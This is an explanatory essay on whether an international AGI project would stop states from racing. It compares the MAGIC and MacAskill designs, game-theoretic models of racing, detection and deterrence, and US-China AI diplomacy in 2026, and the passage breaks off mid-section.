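# Would an internationally controlled AI project end the race between states and their incentive to defect?

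## The proposal and the claim made for it

An international AI project is a single programme that several governments sponsor and oversee to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet. Proposals for one mainly address two dangers: developers in a hurry may build a system that nobody can control, or one country may gain sole control of an advanced system and use it to dominate the others. Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has drafted a treaty for such a project, uses the term for AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

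Some proposals describe an exclusive project, whose members also forbid comparable work anywhere else. Supporters claim that this version would end the race between states. They reason that a state breaking away to build its own system would gain nothing, because the others would find out and punish it first. This argument has several steps, each of which can fail on its own.

### Two designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the stricter design, in which one highly secured facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. The ban would work by limiting compute, which means the specialised chips and the calculation done on them to train and run advanced AI. Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and its size gives a rough measure of how capable the model will be.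 No training run outside the facility could exceed a fixed size. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, chosen with the models of 2023 in mind.

Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also withhold advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from countries that had not signed, and from signatories that broke the rules. Inside the facility, researchers would start from the largest existing models, look for versions they could prove safe, and move to more capable ones only after succeeding. Membership would be open to every country, and the United States and China could champion the project.

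Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They describe a world in which the ban already holds, but a large part of any question about incentives is whether any government would want to enter that world.

MacAskill bases his plan on what the United States might accept. He describes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a January working note that he expects to be wrong in many specifics, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network from the 1960s on. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. He leaves Taiwan out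 of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. China could not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

Members would ban the training of frontier models (the most advanced ones) outside the project, and would contract the project's own training out to one or more AI companies. A country that stayed out could be "in good standing" if it agreed to stop training frontier models. It would then receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the equity. MacAskill reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Countries that refused would get none of this, and members would shut them out of AI-related trade.

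The two plans differ most over speed. MAGIC would go slowly from the start. MacAskill's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Until its lead was secure, his project would probably be the fastest competitor in the race.

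Two other kinds of arrangement go by similar names. One is the shared research centre, such as CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or ITER, the fusion reactor in France. Hausenloy and colleagues cite both as examples of control through concentrated equipment, but cost and complexity keep a single country from building its own ITER. Because a research centre doesn't prohibit work elsewhere, a joint AI laboratory on that pattern would add one more developer and leave the others free to carry on.

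The other is an inspection-only agreement, a treaty that limits and monitors national AI work without creating a joint project. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors for AI would visit data centres or test models. Hausenloy and colleagues consider checks on finished models insufficient, because a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training. A treaty that caps training runs and inspects the hardware beforehand would avoid this objection, and their own moratorium relies on such a cap. The joint facility therefore has to add something to a cap with inspectors, and the obvious candidate is its effect on the fear that drives the race.

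### Racing and defecting

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because a rival may succeed first. Safety measures that reduce performance make this pressure worse. A developer that keeps its system off the internet, or trains it with less compute, has a weaker product than a competitor that does neither, so competition favours less careful developers.

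Defection means breaking the arrangement, and it can take three forms:

- **Secret work outside the project.** A member government might run a large training programme in a data centre that it never declared.
- **Seizure from within.** Forethought gives the case that worries MacAskill: the United States takes full control of the project's data centres once they have produced AGI. His plan includes remote kill switches and divided model files as safeguards against it.
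- **Open withdrawal.** A member might announce that it is leaving and put its national laboratories back to work, perhaps after a change of government.

A non-member, a state that never joined, may also race, but it breaks no promise by doing so. A country in good standing under MacAskill's plan is a mixed case, since it has promised to stop training but has not joined. Members can accuse a defector of breach and invoke any penalties it agreed to in advance, but they can only put pressure on a non-member in ways they could have without the agreement.

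### What it would mean to end the incentive

Supporters and critics both use terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the total value of an outcome to one player. For a government deciding whether to race, it includes the first-mover advantage, which is how much better it is to develop the technology first than second. It also includes the government's part of the shared catastrophe cost, which is the loss to every state if hurried development ends in disaster. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player the best result whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

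People who say that a project "ends the incentive to defect" may mean any of three things. To distinguish them, suppose that a government values having the technology to itself at 10 and its share in a joint project at 6. Its incentive to defect is the difference, 4.

If the project could make the share worth 10 or more, it would remove the incentive, and the government would stay even if it were certain that nobody was watching. Raising the share to 8 would reduce the incentive to 2, but a government that expected to escape detection and punishment would still defect. If the project instead left the share at 6 and threatened a penalty of 5, defecting would yield 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 from staying, so the threat would outweigh the incentive. But the government would still gain 4 by defecting unpunished, so it would stay only while it believed that the inspectors would catch it and the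 other members would punish it.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for an exclusive project runs as follows.

1. States race mainly because each fears that a rival will be first.
2. Shared control of the technology removes that fear.
3. The other members would detect outside work in time.
4. They would carry out the punishment, and it would cost the defector more than it had gained.
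5. No member could seize the project.

Therefore no state gains by defecting.

Premise 1 is about motive. If it is true, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side restrains itself. If states want the lead for its own sake, the race looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Reassurance can resolve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state that expects its rival to hold back still does better by defecting.

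Breakout time is how long a defector needs, from the start of the violation, to reach a capability that others can no longer undo. Detection is timely, or "in time" in the sense of premise 3, if it comes early enough for a response to stop the violation before that point. Hausenloy and colleagues are optimistic about timely detection because chips are physical objects and easy to detect, and because one estimate they cite put the number of actors able to gather enough of them below a hundred. But they concede that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so the members would have to keep lowering the ceiling on compute, and at some point a ceiling may stop being workable.

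Premise 4 requires that penalties be large enough and that states actually impose them. States may not impose a large enough penalty, because doing so would hurt them too. Trade exclusion, MacAskill's main sanction, hurts both sides. Some designers would respond with graduated punishment, in which penalties start small and increase with the gravity or persistence of a violation. Small penalties are easier to impose, but they may not deter a defector close to breakout.

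The premises also depend on one another. Premises 1 and 2 concern removing the incentive to defect, while 3 and 4 concern outweighing whatever incentive remains. Premise 2 depends on premise 3, because owning part of an official laboratory does not reassure a government that suspects a rival of secret work. Open withdrawal does not need to be detected, so only premise 4 addresses it. Premise 5 is needed to address seizure from within, because the other members may be unable to punish a member that has captured the world's most advanced systems.

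The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. It means only that loyal membership is a Nash equilibrium, in which each member does best to stay while the others stay. Racing by every state can also be an equilibrium, since a state that stops alone may only give another state the lead. The five premises could therefore all hold for a working project that no government ever had reason to start. They also don't cover two members who leave together, or a capable non-member whose progress revives the fear among the members. On the risk from non-members, MacAskill notes that his coalition is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. He claims only that the monopoly "could reduce racing".

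Some supporters also claim that the project would give bargaining power to cautious states, meaning those that would accept slower AI progress in exchange for lower risk. This claim does not follow from the five premises and needs its own evidence.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

By then the United States and China had a dialogue on AI. In September their officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks, the first dialogue on the subject under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on further exchanges and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side calls the dialogue a "Super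 Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese side calls it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

An analysis in the defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) classes all this as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. The dialogue has no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI development in either country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

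The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November Trump went further and announced "joint guardrails" with China, which was new for him, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).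 In early December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two men were days away from their fourth meeting that year.

Neither government was offering to slow down. In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's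 access to advanced chips. Washington was restricting chips to stay ahead, whereas MAGIC's members would do so to enforce a ban on everyone. Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, while MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States.

Beijing's public language was more cooperative, but its plans were also competitive. War on the Rocks reported that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. MacAskill considered a UN-led project but preferred a coalition of democracies, partly because he expected the Security Council to deadlock.

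## Why states race, and what a joint project changes in the payoffs

The first two premises are that states race mainly because each fears a rival, and that shared control removes that fear. Public statements cannot settle whether these premises are true. A leader who says "Whoever wins SI wins" may fear losing or may simply want to win. A government with either motive would make Bessent's argument that the American lead protects against dangerous Chinese models. Researchers have instead built models in which they assign each outcome a value and work out what a self-interested government would do. They cannot learn from these models what leaders want, but they can work out which goals and beliefs would allow a joint project to make a difference.

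### Enmity, information and the number of rivals

Later authors mostly start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

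In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but disaster also becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. With n teams and enmity e, this happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ is 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster, and five run an 80% risk. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

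If the two enemies know exactly how capable both of them are, their risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was the safest condition throughout. This matters for what inspectors should report, because confirming that a rival is keeping to a limit is reassuring, but a precise account of how close the rival's capabilities are might not be.

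They also recommended merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce both the enmity and the number of competitors. But the teams in their model cannot stop racing and can choose only how careful to be, so the model cannot show whether a government would hold back if its rival did.

### A single choice between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, model that choice in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. Each can hold back, developing AI at a baseline pace, or race, going faster and neglecting the risks. The researchers assume that one of the two is certain to develop AGI.

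The country that develops the technology first receives A. The second receives B, its gain from adopting a technology that another country developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, the shared harm from catastrophe.

If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, but it also loses c by racing. If the gain exceeds c, the country does better by racing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, the country does better by holding back too, and the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

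Now suppose the rival races. Both countries will bear c whatever the first country does, so c no longer counts against racing. The first country still gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by speeding up. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing however bad the catastrophe is, and mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c = 1 and a trust dilemma if c = 2. The table gives one country's average payoff in each situation and in two cases of benefit-sharing.

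| Case | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, B = 2 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 2, B = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Trust dilemma |
| c = 1, B = 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7 | Trust dilemma |
| c = 1, B = 6 only if both held back | 8 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Trust dilemma |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a more pessimistic model, which covers only the case where the rival is already racing. States must decide when to deploy AGI, second place is worth almost nothing, and a disaster harms both winner and loser. Because the disaster appears in both players' payoffs, its size cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. A larger disaster therefore deters no state from deploying, and it widens the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect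 to lose by doing so.

Tan says his result differs from RAND's because RAND describes governments before a race begins, when a rival might still hold back. If he is right, warnings about catastrophe could help prevent a race but would do little to stop one already under way. He finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to race in the pessimistic model too.

### What sharing the benefits does

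Neither country in RAND's model can propose a joint project, so its effect has to be represented as a change in A, B, x or c. The most direct change is to B. Suppose the project guarantees the second-place country a larger share of the benefits, raising B from 2 to 6. The gain from racing then falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, the case with c = 1 changes, without any punishment, from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. To this extent, the model supports premise 2.

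Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, though. A country whose rival races gets 7 by racing too and 6.2 by holding back, a difference of 0.8. If the rival holds back, the country gets 0.2 less by racing than by holding back too. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will do the same. Sharing makes cooperation possible, but the countries still need another source of that confidence.

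A project can lower this requirement by giving countries the larger share only when both have held back, as in the table's last row. Racing alone then yields 6.6 instead of 7.8, because a racer that fails to arrive first gets no share, and the confidence required falls to about 53%. MacAskill's offer to countries "in good standing" sets a similar condition, since a country that trains frontier models forfeits its benefits. How well the condition works depends on how well members can tell who has been racing.

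Raising B from 2 to 6 while A stays at 10 assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing. This may be roughly true of medical discoveries or useful software, but it is much less true of market share and not true at all of a military lead. If the loser's gain comes out of the winner's payoff, a transfer of only 2 (so that A = 8 and B = 4) also brings the gain from racing down to 0.8. But a country that has raced and won can refuse to hand anything over. It then keeps its 10, so racing alone again yields at least 6.6, compared with 6 for mutual restraint, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

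So sharing ends the incentive to race only if the project creates value the countries would not have had separately, or if it can make a winner hand over some of its gains after winning. The second condition requires some power over a state that has just developed AGI, which premises 4 and 5 cover. A government that dislikes risk might also value the transfer as insurance, but RAND's model includes only average payoffs.

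Money may be the wrong thing to share, because a government that fears military domination will not feel much safer for owning some equity. Two earlier proposals address this fear more directly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends designing systems that several parties can control together, for example by incorporating the beliefs and values of many users, so that parties can have a say without being first. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests, as one of its more speculative ideas, that a neutral coalition with its own advanced technology could make falling behind less dangerous. Both proposals would raise B by making second place safer, but neither paper estimates by how much.

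A joint project might also fail to avoid the catastrophe cost, c. MAGIC would take the slower path that avoids it, but MacAskill's faster project might incur part of it, which would make membership worth less than the table implies.

### If states put survival first

The great powers could be in either game, depending on how A − B compares with c. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-developed case for the trust dilemma. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper grants two assumptions to those who want the United States to race. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper argues that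 these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

The most immediate danger of racing is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres before the AI system is finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rival failed to grasp the stakes or thought it could win the race itself. A state that avoids war must still control the system, and a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner. If the state keeps control, a handful of people will command a force that no court or legislature can check, which could end the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend.

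Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In RAND's model, with the values used above, the chance had to be 80%. Nobody has measured either set of payoffs, but the difference matters for policy because crude verification would be enough if the threshold were one in nine.

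A weak point in their argument is that a decisive military advantage also makes winning more valuable. It raises both A − B and c, and the kind of game depends on which rises more. In their example of a survival-minded state that races anyway, the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Fear of the rival drives this decision, as in premise 1, and anything that lowered the 20% below 10% would reverse it.

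A joint project is not the obvious way to end the race. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which changes what each side believes about the other but not the payoffs. They recommend an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence. Their case supports an inspection-only agreement at least as well as it supports a joint laboratory, which would still build the system they consider so dangerous.

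### Four worlds, and a 15% risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how much each of two states, which may differ in capability, would have to fear disaster before it paused. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

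In the model, a safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C is the harm from losing control of the system. σ measures technological uncertainty, and the larger it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of disaster, or races, which speeds up its development but carries a 15% chance of disaster if it wins.

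For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if C is below about 1.6, that is, if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption". Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races ("Safe Harmony").

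The fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead would give it an 88% chance of winning if both states behaved alike. For values of C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has much to lose and will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its only chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause doesn't help, because it already knows this. The laggard's recklessness may also give it leverage in negotiations.

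States move between these worlds as the quantities change. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the level of fear at which a mutual pause between two equal states becomes stable, from about 1.6 to 0.8. A project that shared its benefits would try to lower W, which corresponds to raising B in RAND's model. Doubling σ has nearly the same effect, because a state has less reason to sprint when it is unsure whether the sprint would succeed. A larger C gives both states more reason to pause.

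The 15% is an important assumption. In support, the paper cites surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. It also acknowledges that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. Using 5% instead raises the first threshold from 1.6 to 2.9, so a government that accepted the lower estimate would have to regard disaster as nearly twice as bad before it agreed to pause.

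"Pause" also has an odd meaning in these calculations, because when both states pause, one of them still develops ASI safely and gains the winner's advantage. The formulas describe a slow, careful contest more than the moratorium in the paper's subtitle, under which nobody would gain that advantage. If anything, they fit a cautious joint project better than a ban.

Roussel and colleagues believe that the world is moving towards the conditions for a pause, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but they are weaker evidence of how the people who would decide on a pause weigh disaster against winning the race. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are evidence against their view.

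### How much winning is worth

In most of these models, the pressure to race comes from the gap in payoff between first and second place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the gap is as large as advocates of racing suppose. Progress may be more gradual, and domination may require a lead of many steps in capability rather than the single decisive step that advocates tend to imagine. Dung also co-wrote the preprint on the four worlds, so the two papers are not independent.

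Such a lead would be hard to build and hard to keep. Catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leading one. Spies can also steal the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced states. A state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also turn to sabotage or missile strikes. The main objection is that AI systems may soon improve their successors so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an acceleration would make loss of control more likely, and that a state that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate others. They do not consider these arguments conclusive.

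They summarise the argument in a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They start from the advocates' version, in which mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4, so racing is dominant. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, but this still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes only when they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect their doubts about the winner's advantage. A state whose rival holds back then does equally well by holding back or racing, so a slightly more optimistic view of victory would restore the prisoner's dilemma.

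They also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling, because when one state accelerates, the other becomes convinced that it has no choice but to race. This supports premise 1. In 2025 they could still argue that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers moved freely between countries. If that was right, it was a good time for reassurance, though Tan's result suggests that it may not last.

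### Leaders who see it differently

The opposing case can arise even when governments are rational. A leader may think the winner will take everything. A leader may also expect AGI to cure diseases and create wealth, and so see every year of delay as a loss. Or a leader may believe that researchers can only learn to control advanced systems by building them. For such a leader, c is small. It could even be negative if the benefits of speed outweigh its dangers.

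That last possibility, in which both sides prefer racing together to holding back together, would defeat a joint project altogether. Theorists call this game a deadlock, and unlike the two dilemmas, it gives the sides no shared interest in restraint for a project to protect. Abraham and colleagues exclude it by making c positive, and they consider a negative value implausible. But whether a race is a deadlock depends on the payoffs and the level of risk. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always careful earn 59 each. Two who are never careful earn 68 each, reduced by the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. Carelessness is therefore worse for the pair only if that chance exceeds about 13%, and many informed people put the danger from AI below that.

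Nobody has measured A, B, x or c for any government. Abraham and colleagues show what follows if the gain from racing is larger or smaller than the catastrophe cost, but leave open which is true. They also assume that speed causes risk, that one racer creates as much danger as two, and that the race has only two entrants. In their many-round version of the game, fear of later retaliation can help sustain restraint, but the values are just as uncertain.

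Their most doubtful assumption may be that both governments see the same risks. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3 as before, suppose one government puts the catastrophe cost at 2 and the other puts it at 1. The more worried government would hold back if its rival did. But the other will race regardless, and the worried one, knowing this, will race too.

Sharing the benefits can still help in this case. With B at 6, the gain from racing is 0.8, less than either government's estimate of the cost, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. But if the sceptical government estimates the cost at 0.5, the project would have to raise B above 7.5, giving the runner-up more than three quarters of what the winner gets.

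## How likely detection and how large a penalty it takes to deter a defector

If a government could still gain by racing after the benefits are shared, the members of a project have to threaten a penalty that outweighs that gain. The threat works only if they are likely enough to detect a defection in time and to act on it. The likelihood required depends on how much the defector stands to gain and lose.

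### The basic condition

Take compliance as the zero point. A government that defects successfully gains G. If the other members stop it and punish it, it loses L. Let d be the chance of timely detection, and s the chance that the members then carry out a punishment that works. Defection fails with probability d × s and otherwise succeeds, so on average it is worth

(1 − ds) × G − ds × L.

Compliance is the better choice when this is below zero, which happens when

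d × s > G / (G + L).

If G equals L, d × s must exceed 0.5 to deter defection. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten but the members act on only half of those, d × s is 0.45 and defection is still worthwhile. If G is ten times L, d × s must exceed 0.91, and even a 95% chance at each step (0.9025 together) isn't quite enough.

| Gain compared with loss | d × s must exceed | d needed if s = 0.9 | d needed if s = 0.5 |
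|---|---|---|---|
| G is half of L | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| G equals L | 0.50 | 0.56 | impossible |
| G is three times L | 0.75 | 0.83 | impossible |
| G is ten times L | 0.91 | impossible | impossible |

Better inspection cannot make up for members' unwillingness to act, because d × s can never be larger than s. In theory, a large enough penalty can offset poor detection. If d × s is only 0.1, the threat still deters a defector when L is more than nine times G. But members may be less willing to impose a heavier penalty, so s may fall as L rises.

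L also depends on whether the punishment lets the defector keep the technology. In the earlier example, sole possession is worth 10 and a share in the project is worth 6, so G is 4. If the defector paid a penalty of 5 but kept the technology, it would be only 1 worse off than if it had complied. L would then be 1, and the required chance of detection would be 4/5, or 0.8. If the members instead closed down its programme and expelled it with nothing, L would be 6 and the required chance would fall to 0.4.

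A joint project has an advantage over an inspection-only agreement in deterring defection, because it can expel a member from something valuable. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium whose members pool their AI models and research. The pool becomes more useful as more developers contribute, so an expelled member would lose more. Access would end automatically within 72 hours of a confirmed violation, which is meant to keep political bargaining out of sanctions. However, a full member would already have copies of the shared models and would lose only later ones.

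All four quantities are the defector's own estimates, so the inspectors' actual skill will not deter a government that wrongly believes it can hide a data centre.

### Detection in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates this condition for a verified pause between two leading AI powers, an agreement that relies on inspection alone. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer, and 1.0 from an open race. A detected defector ends up back in the open race, so G is 0.7 and L is 1.5. The required chance of timely detection is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the rival has 12 months to respond, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a violation are enough to deter defection.

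At this level of monitoring, as Gan points out, a government that defected anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring protects a country only against a rival whose payoffs and beliefs match the assumptions. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, this would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

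Timely detection also becomes harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each side's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months while its AI development is paused. A secret programme launched later has more chips, so it catches up with the paused leader sooner. This would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Over those two years, the inspectors' chance of finding a violation in time would fall from 32% to about 17%. The members could pay for more inspection, but in the example this stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the limit to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from ever starting.

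A follower that closely matches the leader is harder to deter because it can catch up sooner. If it has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The more dependable finding is that a pause becomes harder to police if chip stocks keep growing. An agreement that also limited those stocks would last longer under the same assumptions.

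### Repetition

States deal with one another for years, so each can make its future cooperation depend on whether the others cooperate now. According to the folk theorem of game theory, players in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no known last round can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future. They can do this with a grim trigger strategy, for example, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

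Suppose that a government values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Under the grim trigger, it cooperates if

δ ≥ (defection payoff − cooperation payoff) / (defection payoff − punishment payoff).

In RAND's one-round prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding payoffs were 6.6 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for mutual racing. If the countries played that game repeatedly, deterring defection would require a δ of at least 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. This threshold is again G/(G + L), where G is the one-time gain from defecting and L is the loss in each later round, but it now applies to patience (δ) instead of d × s.

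The result no longer holds if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish defection in that round, so both sides defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, defecting in the round before carries no further penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Young applies the theorem to AGI developers and finds that cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishment is credible. But the proof sketch uses a version of the theorem that assumes every player sees every move, whereas the model's audits catch 80% of the violators they examine. If auditors examined half of the developers in each round, they would catch only 40% of violators. Young also assumes that the game continues forever, whatever anyone builds.

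### A prize that ends the game

This last assumption is the most doubtful for AGI. A state that has gained a decisive advantage may be able to ignore sanctions or disable the countries that would impose them. The later punishments that the grim trigger depends on would then never happen.

Abraham and colleagues allow for this in a many-round version of their model. In each round, both countries choose between holding back and racing. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round and the game continues. Otherwise it arrives, the countries collect the payoffs of the one-round game, and the game ends. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both hold back, D each if both race, F for a country that races alone, and E for one that holds back alone.

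Under the grim trigger, holding back is worth more than defecting if

(A + B)/2 + C × p/(1 − p) > (A + B)/2 − c + D × p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the value of permanent restraint, and p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is the value of permanent mutual racing plus the defector's extra gain in the one round in which it races alone. The example keeps A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1 from before and adds interim returns of C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3.

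| | Value of restraint | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 6 + 2 × 9 = 24 | 6 − 1 + 1 × 9 + 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 15.96 |
| p = 0.1 | 6 + 2 × 0.11 = 6.22 | 6 − 1 + 1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.75 |

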